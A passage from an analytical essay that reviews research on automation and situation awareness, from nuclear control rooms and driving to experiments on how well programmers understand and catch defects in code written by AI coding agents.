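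There is even less evidence for the stronger version of the hypothesis, that awareness drops sharply when automation helps to choose the action as well as analysing information. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation. The meta-analysis gives an average τ of −0.90 for performance after a failure, but that average comes from only two of the six, with values of −0.82 and −1, both from Manzey's own research group. Three of the six measured awareness. Two of those found no relation, and the third found a τ of −0.71.

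### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the hypothesis applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of the three found that it was related to automation.

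Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the hypothesis on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios with a computerised procedure system. Each crew carried out the steps by hand in one scenario and had a different degree of automation in each of the other three.

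In every scenario the crew began by testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the leak. Later a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown set off the relief system again, and each time the crew had to deal with the stuck valve.

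The experimenters measured response times, task performance and workload. To measure awareness, they asked the operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant readings had been, and compared their answers with experts' ratings.

Operators agreed with the experts more as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Automation had a fairly large effect, accounting for about 30% of the variation in the scores (p = 0.01). It had no significant effect on workload, response times or how well crews handled the stuck valve.

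### The argument over the nuclear result

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, partly because the valve failed while the computer procedure system, which was meant to help the crew with the plant, kept working. An assistant that keeps working might well help people manage a fault, so finding no harm from more of its help is weak evidence of what happens when the assistant breaks down.

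Endsley sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point, arguing that automation often runs into problems because of a fault in the equipment around it. In the simulator, the stuck valve also kept the automated procedure from moving to its next step. But the crews did not have to work without an assistant they had come to depend on, or catch it giving bad advice, which are the clearest cases the hypothesis covers. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

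The awareness measure is a bigger problem. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that ratings made after the scenario may reflect what operators had worked out by the end, rather than what they knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the same fault kept recurring, so operators had to keep it in mind throughout. They also said that stopping a simulation to ask questions disrupts realistic work, and that nobody has a well-validated measure of awareness for process control.

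Those are good reasons to want a different measure, but they don't show that this one works. The researchers developed it as a simpler replacement for an eye-tracking measure, whose scores correlated with scores from a freeze-probe technique at a magnitude of about 0.5. That correlation may not hold for importance ratings. The result shows that operators with more automation had a better idea of which readings mattered, but not that they knew more about the plant's current state.

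Endsley also doubted the result because the confidence intervals for the different conditions overlapped. This objection fails because each crew worked under every condition. Large differences between crews can make the intervals wide even when nearly every crew improves from one condition to the next.

As the degree of automation rose, the operators reported more trouble working with it and feeling more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given these ratings more weight. But the controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment had judged their own awareness poorly, and the nuclear operators may just have disliked an unfamiliar system. Their ratings justify looking for problems that the other measures missed, but don't establish that there were any.

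### What eight crews can show

An experiment that finds no effect may have missed a real one. With eight crews, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown only if the average slowdown is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If that standard deviation were 30 seconds, automation would have to slow crews by about 35 seconds on average, and the experiment could easily miss a 15-second delay.

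Wickens and colleagues questioned the study's statistical power, and Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They conceded that power may have been somewhat low for response times and task performance, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. With the larger data set, they reported 94% power and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

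This makes a large effect in this kind of work less likely. But a study with high power to detect a large delay can have low power to detect a small one. A confidence interval would be more useful to a plant manager. Suppose a delay of up to 20 seconds is harmless. An interval from 10 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower would rule out a harmful delay, while one from 20 seconds faster to 60 seconds slower would not, even though neither result would be statistically significant.

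Repeating the fault may also have hidden an effect of automation. After the first scenario, a crew had reason to expect another stuck valve, whereas a real failure may come after years without one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that many crews did not settle on the simple solution, and that the time they took to apply it varied a great deal. This fairly answers the suggestion that crews had merely learned the solution, but greater variation from other causes also makes it harder to detect any effect of automation on response times.

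The two sides also disagree about what would refute the hypothesis. Endsley takes it to mean that automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, depending on the display, the task and what else people have to do. On that reading, a few experiments without an effect are only weak evidence against it. Jamieson and Skraaning take it as a general prediction about increasing automation, so it should hold in a realistic control room unless its supporters say in advance where it won't.

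Endsley's version is more plausible but less useful to a designer who wants to know what a particular system will do. She cites accidents as evidence that the problem affects experts as well as students, and classes 58% of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review as out-of-the-loop problems. These cases show that experienced pilots can lose awareness, but they don't show how the risk changes with the degree of automation, because the review doesn't count the flights that went well.

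The nuclear experiment suggests that automating a control room's procedures doesn't always cause a large loss of awareness. It doesn't show that operators would cope equally well if the procedure system gave a wrong instruction.

### Other control rooms and cars

Unlike Jamieson and Skraaning, Tao (2021) found that a high level of automation in nuclear emergency operating procedures reduced operators' awareness, though performance was good and mental workload was lower. The two studies dealt with similar automation in the same industry, so the contrast between student tasks and complex work can't fully explain why results differ.

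In rail signalling, Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation rose, both in normal running and during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. They still concluded that a middle level could bring much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost and with less complexity. The results support the hypothesis's predictions about the benefits of automation. They also show that those benefits can persist when the work is disrupted, although a disrupted timetable is a different problem from a failed computer.

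Research on driving provides more evidence that what people do with their freed attention matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and highly automated driving, which also takes over the steering. With either system, drivers who did other things were less aware than when driving by hand. But the review describes the two as markedly different for the driver, who still has to attend to the road when using cruise control but can turn to something else in a highly automated car.

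The degree of automation may therefore affect awareness mainly by changing what people are free to do. Two drivers of the same car can use that freedom differently, so we can't predict how aware each will be from the car's degree of automation alone.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis because earlier findings on partly automated cars conflicted. For example, some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others had not. They pooled studies of workload, where drivers look and how much they do besides driving, which are related to awareness but don't measure it directly. The meta-analysis also compares partial automation with manual driving, so it can't show whether awareness falls steadily over several degrees of automation.

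### Whether awareness explains anything

Some critics think debates over how to measure situation awareness miss a deeper problem. John Flach warned in the 1990s that the idea becomes circular when an investigator says a crew acted wrongly because it had lost awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is that the crew acted wrongly. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later extended this criticism to other popular terms such as complacency, arguing that they replace one label with another without explaining how anything happened.

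This criticism applies to part of the meta-analysis. Its measures of awareness included not only questionnaires and freeze probes but also some mistakes, such as following a computer's wrong advice without noticing the error. Explaining such mistakes as the result of lost awareness would be circular. Using the same kind of mistake to measure both awareness and performance would also make the two appear to fall together.

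Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of awareness by arguing that researchers can measure it separately from performance, for example with a freeze probe before a failure. If people who give worse answers to the probe then take longer to recover, their answers have predicted their later performance. Endsley cites two studies in which better awareness went with faster takeovers after an automation problem. Such correlations don't prove that awareness caused the faster response, since more skilled people may do better on both, but they answer the charge that the concept is circular.

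Researchers could also avoid the word and speak only of how quickly people detect failures and whether they act correctly. Much of the evidence would survive:

- Automation improves routine performance, which is the best-supported result of the meta-analysis.
- People tend to do worse after a failure if they had more automation, although the nine experiments leave the size and even the existence of a general effect uncertain.
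- Licensed nuclear crews showed no significant difference in response times or in how well they handled the stuck valve.
- Air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic, and people overlooked gauge failures that a consistent computer had missed.

The nuclear study and the laboratory results would then seem to contradict each other much less. The rise in awareness that Jamieson and Skraaning found would disappear, leaving a weak tendency for awareness to fall as automation rises in the laboratory and no detectable effect in one kind of control room. But a single detection time would not show the gap between noticing a problem and understanding it, which was wide aboard the Manawanui.

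### Whether automation comes in levels

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues object to the other half of the hypothesis, that automation increases along a scale. They argue that designers should ask how people and machines depend on one another, and what each needs to know about the other's work. In their block-collecting game, for instance, a partner that displayed its current target would have the same level of autonomy as one that didn't, but the two would probably be very different to work with.

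Some practitioners have also found levels of automation unhelpful. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had defined a simple hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. After using it, several airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many ways. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes, though one audience's silence proves little.

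Kaber, who had helped develop one of these scales, accepted that the experimental results were inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wanted finer levels and better data, and thought designers should keep using the existing models in the meantime because they are convenient and nothing better is available. He also noted that the car industry had adopted levels for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer levels would predict behaviour any better. They add that the car industry's scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both affect how a car moves.

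Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. A simpler model could distinguish only between machines that inform people and machines that choose for them, rather than treating every step on a ten-level scale as meaningful. A more elaborate one could include the display and the person's other tasks, but researchers would need experiments that vary each addition separately.

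Levels of automation also leave some practical questions open. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they faced questions such as whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or one that coordinates them, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Two control rooms with the same degree of automation could differ in these ways, and the differences might well affect who notices a failure.

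These objections don't undermine a careful comparison of two particular systems. If controllers recover more slowly when software resolves conflicts than when it only highlights them, a control centre choosing between those two products should take the result seriously. It has much less reason to expect another product to have the same effect just because a researcher assigned it the same level of automation.

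## Whether the finding carries over to people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. A programmer might ask one to add refunds to a billing system. The agent then reads the existing code, edits a dozen files, runs tests and reports that it has finished. Anthropic, an AI company, says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. Programmers who work this way remain responsible for code they didn't write. If the rule of 2000 applies to them, they probably know less about that code than about code they wrote themselves.

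### How reviewing code differs from watching an aircraft

An aircraft picking up ice keeps changing while the pilot looks at the instruments. Code stays the same until somebody edits it, so a reviewer can read it slowly or come back to it the next day. Programmers also use software that stores every version and can display a "diff", a list of the lines added and removed. With a diff, a reviewer doesn't have to remember the earlier code the way a pilot glancing back at a mode indicator has to remember what it showed before.

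Some of the earlier explanations therefore can't apply. Programmers feel no control forces when they write code, so they lose none when an agent writes it. Attenuation is also unlikely to matter, because it concerns the immediate effects of a person's own movements. Detection time matters less, since a fault found after an hour may do no harm if nobody has used the code yet. But some agents delete files or make payments as they work, so their supervisors have to catch mistakes in time, as pilots do.

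The other explanations should still apply. Someone who accepts an agent's design doesn't have to compare it with the alternatives. People who write code by hand try things and watch them fail, which may teach them how a program behaves, much as steering taught Kessel and Wickens's students how their cursor behaved. Agents also free people's attention for other things. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

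Woods and Sarter's distinction between available and observable information may matter even more for people supervising AI agents than in a cockpit. A 2,000-line diff makes every change available, but the reviewer still has to work out which ones matter. If the agent overlooked a requirement, no line in the diff shows the omission.

### The argument that agents make people passive

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the current design of agents turns people from active workers into passive reviewers, and that reviewing weakens the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and reading output that it produces faster than they can review. They get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the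 practice that would help them spot a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on users' reactions, so if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could make agents produce more of it.

This position paper reports no experiment, but some of the evidence it cites comes from people who use AI. In one study, experienced developers trusted that an agent would follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers who complain that they can't stay engaged. This evidence suggests that people take shortcuts when they review an agent's work, but it doesn't show that they would check their own work any better.

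Mitchell and colleagues argue that passive reviewing leads to lost awareness, relying mainly on research into older automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* and work on the out-of-the-loop problem. The comparison with AI agents is reasonable, but the older findings are inconsistent. In Endsley and Kaber's game, for instance, students understood the situation better when the computer did everything than when they played by hand.

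Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder. This reply is fair when an agent is spending money, but weaker when a programmer lets the agent finish and then reads the diff.

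### Tests that could not have found the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. In each of six short Python tasks, their 36 participants had to ask an agent to write one function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch.

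Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes as well | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
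| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

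Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their success varied widely from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. They were about as inaccurate in judging their own work as the air traffic controllers in Willems and Truitt's study were in judging their own awareness. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not.

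In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. In the charges task, for example, someone could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work, or test a cancelled charge, and find nothing wrong. Testing a charge and an equal refund for the same member would expose the defect, because the total should be zero.

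The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 29, participants relied on the required checks or on general ones, such as rerunning an example.
- In five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
- In four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never had the evidence in front of them. Most of them were busy testing but had not worked out what could go wrong, which takes an understanding of the task, so simple inattention doesn't explain this well. Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

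Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This doesn't prove that longer checking would have found more defects, because repairing the code also takes time.

No one in the experiment wrote the main tasks' code themselves, so it can't show that the agent's involvement made people miss anything. A programmer working by hand might also merge back-to-back classes by mistake and test the code just as badly. Dissanayake and colleagues also chose defects that would pass the checks, and at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch agents' mistakes at work.

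### Looking for errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared self-written with machine-written code. Its 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an LLM chat tool, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters did not tell them that a comprehension test would follow.

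An experimenter then planted errors in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus or changing a number by one. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

| Program | Errors found | Average length of search | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with the LLM | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
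| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last column allow for differences in skill, task and order. The difference between the first two rows is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The much larger gap between the last two rows suggests that people learn a good deal about a program by prompting for it and fitting the results together. The comparison with unseen code is slightly uneven, because the unseen code contained five errors and the other programs contained four.

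This experiment tests whether writing a program helps people notice when someone else alters it. The experimenter made every change, so the experiment doesn't compare self-made changes with external ones. It is therefore closer to the Illinois experiments on detecting failures than to a direct test of the rule of 2000.

Memory seems to account for much of the advantage, which is consistent with the generation effect. Of the errors they found in their own code, participants said they found 59.3% because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the generated code. Each kind of program contained 140 errors in total. Participants found roughly 74 by memory and 50 by other means in their own code, and roughly 38 by memory and 74 by other means in the generated code. Anyone who remembered a line could see that it was wrong. But participants searched for the errors in the same session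 in which they wrote the programs, and a programmer who returns to a program after six months will remember much less.

The generated code may also have been harder to read. Eight participants said it differed from what they expected, for instance because it used functions they didn't know. A yoked comparison could test this by giving both programs to a second person who wrote neither. If that person also found more errors in the handwritten program, authorship would not fully explain the difference.

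Participants were somewhat aware of the difference. Twelve of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their own code better, three said the opposite and 18 gave both programs the same rating. Higher ratings correlated with faster searches.

Using the LLM cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, a much larger difference than the extra half minute of searching. But the programs were tiny, and participants knew there were errors to find. Programmers at work usually don't know this, and a missed error can waste far more than ten minutes.

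Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edits code directly, as most coding agents do. The others used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI, because it is hard to stop people from using it.

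The agent's users built more accurate websites in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were worse at recalling what the code contained and explaining what a given piece was for, but no worse at answering what would happen if someone changed a given piece. Questions about changes come closest to projection, and Willems and Truitt's controllers also did no worse on questions about the future when they only monitored traffic. But Balepur and colleagues showed the students the piece of code in question, so the students could work out the answer on the spot.

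The students then had to extend their websites without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete websites. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for this head start, the students who had used the agent did worse than those who hadn't.

People may know what a program written by an agent does without knowing how it works. In a preliminary check for *VibeJam* (2026), people who had built websites with agents correctly answered 87.5% of questions about their site's features, but only 62.5% of questions about which functions its code contained. Guessing would have given 50%.

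The best-known experiment concerns essays, and it is weak evidence about awareness. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays over three sessions, using an LLM, a search engine or no tool. The 18 people who used the LLM were significantly worse at quoting from their own essays, while the search engine group did about as well as the group without a tool. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues object that reciting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument, and that an LLM's sentences may be harder to memorise. They also found that the original paper gives contradictory accounts of who quoted better in a fourth session, in which 18 people switched conditions.

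Other experiments have shown no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues mention one by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with so few people.

### Failing to learn and failing to notice

Much of the research on AI assistance tests learning, so it bears only indirectly on awareness. A programmer may know a library thoroughly and still overlook a changed line in her own program, or she may notice the change without ever having learned how the library works.

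In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers used Trio, a Python library new to them, to complete two tasks. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI help. According to a summary by Anthropic, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

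The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them. Some of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. Less practice could eventually make people worse at reviewing an agent's work, because a reviewer who doesn't know how Trio handles errors may miss the fault in a line of code. But the quiz didn't ask people about their own programs, so it doesn't show that they had lost track of those programs.

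How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rely on. People also chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have scored well anyway. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was no longer available.

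AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with access to AI. The students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. Perhaps they used the AI to explain the topic, while many of Shen and Tamkin's programmers used it to finish the task.

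### Remedies that researchers have tried

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers engaged, such as having them record their own decision before they see the agent's, or planting known errors to check whether they are paying attention. They do not test any of these with agents, and the few experiments relevant to remedies are small.

In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who used an agent understood their code less well than students who wrote their own, even though the agent showed each edit as a diff they could accept or reject and summarised what it had done. The summaries may have helped a little, but no group used the agent without them, so the study can't show whether they did. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task description in as their prompt tended to understand less.

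A different kind of display may change what people understand. Oertel and colleagues report that Chou and colleagues tried an interface that shows an agent's program as a graph, and found that the 16 developers who took part focused more on how the program's components relate. That focus could be useful in a large system, but it doesn't mean the developers noticed more errors.

Telling people they will need the information later might help more. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), each with 172 people, on the effects of using an external aid instead of memory. People who relied more on the aid did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When people had to use the aid but knew the test was coming, the loss almost disappeared. This supports the view that awareness depends on attention, because the aid itself evidently did not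 stop people from remembering. An employer could try this by telling programmers they will have to explain an agent's code to a colleague.

Feedback on mistakes may also help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, but they chose better tests and understood the results better. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

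A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by a correct task. Only six people faced the second sequence, so this is weak evidence.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback about their own thinking led them to hand less mental work to LLM assistants. Handing over less work might help people keep their skills, but it is not the same as catching more errors.

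Having AI agents work in smaller steps is a popular idea, but little evidence supports it. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they already ask for less code at a time so that they can follow it. But smaller steps mean more approval requests, and people may stop reading them.

Asking reviewers for a prediction might address the failures in *Looks Fine to Me* more directly. Before approving the billing code, a reviewer would have to write down what a member owes after a £50 charge and a £50 refund, then run that case. Experimenters could test this by planting the same defects in programs that people had written themselves and in programs an agent had written for them. Half of each group would make predictions before approving the code. The experiment would show whether predictions help, and whether people who use an agent need them more than people who write their own code.
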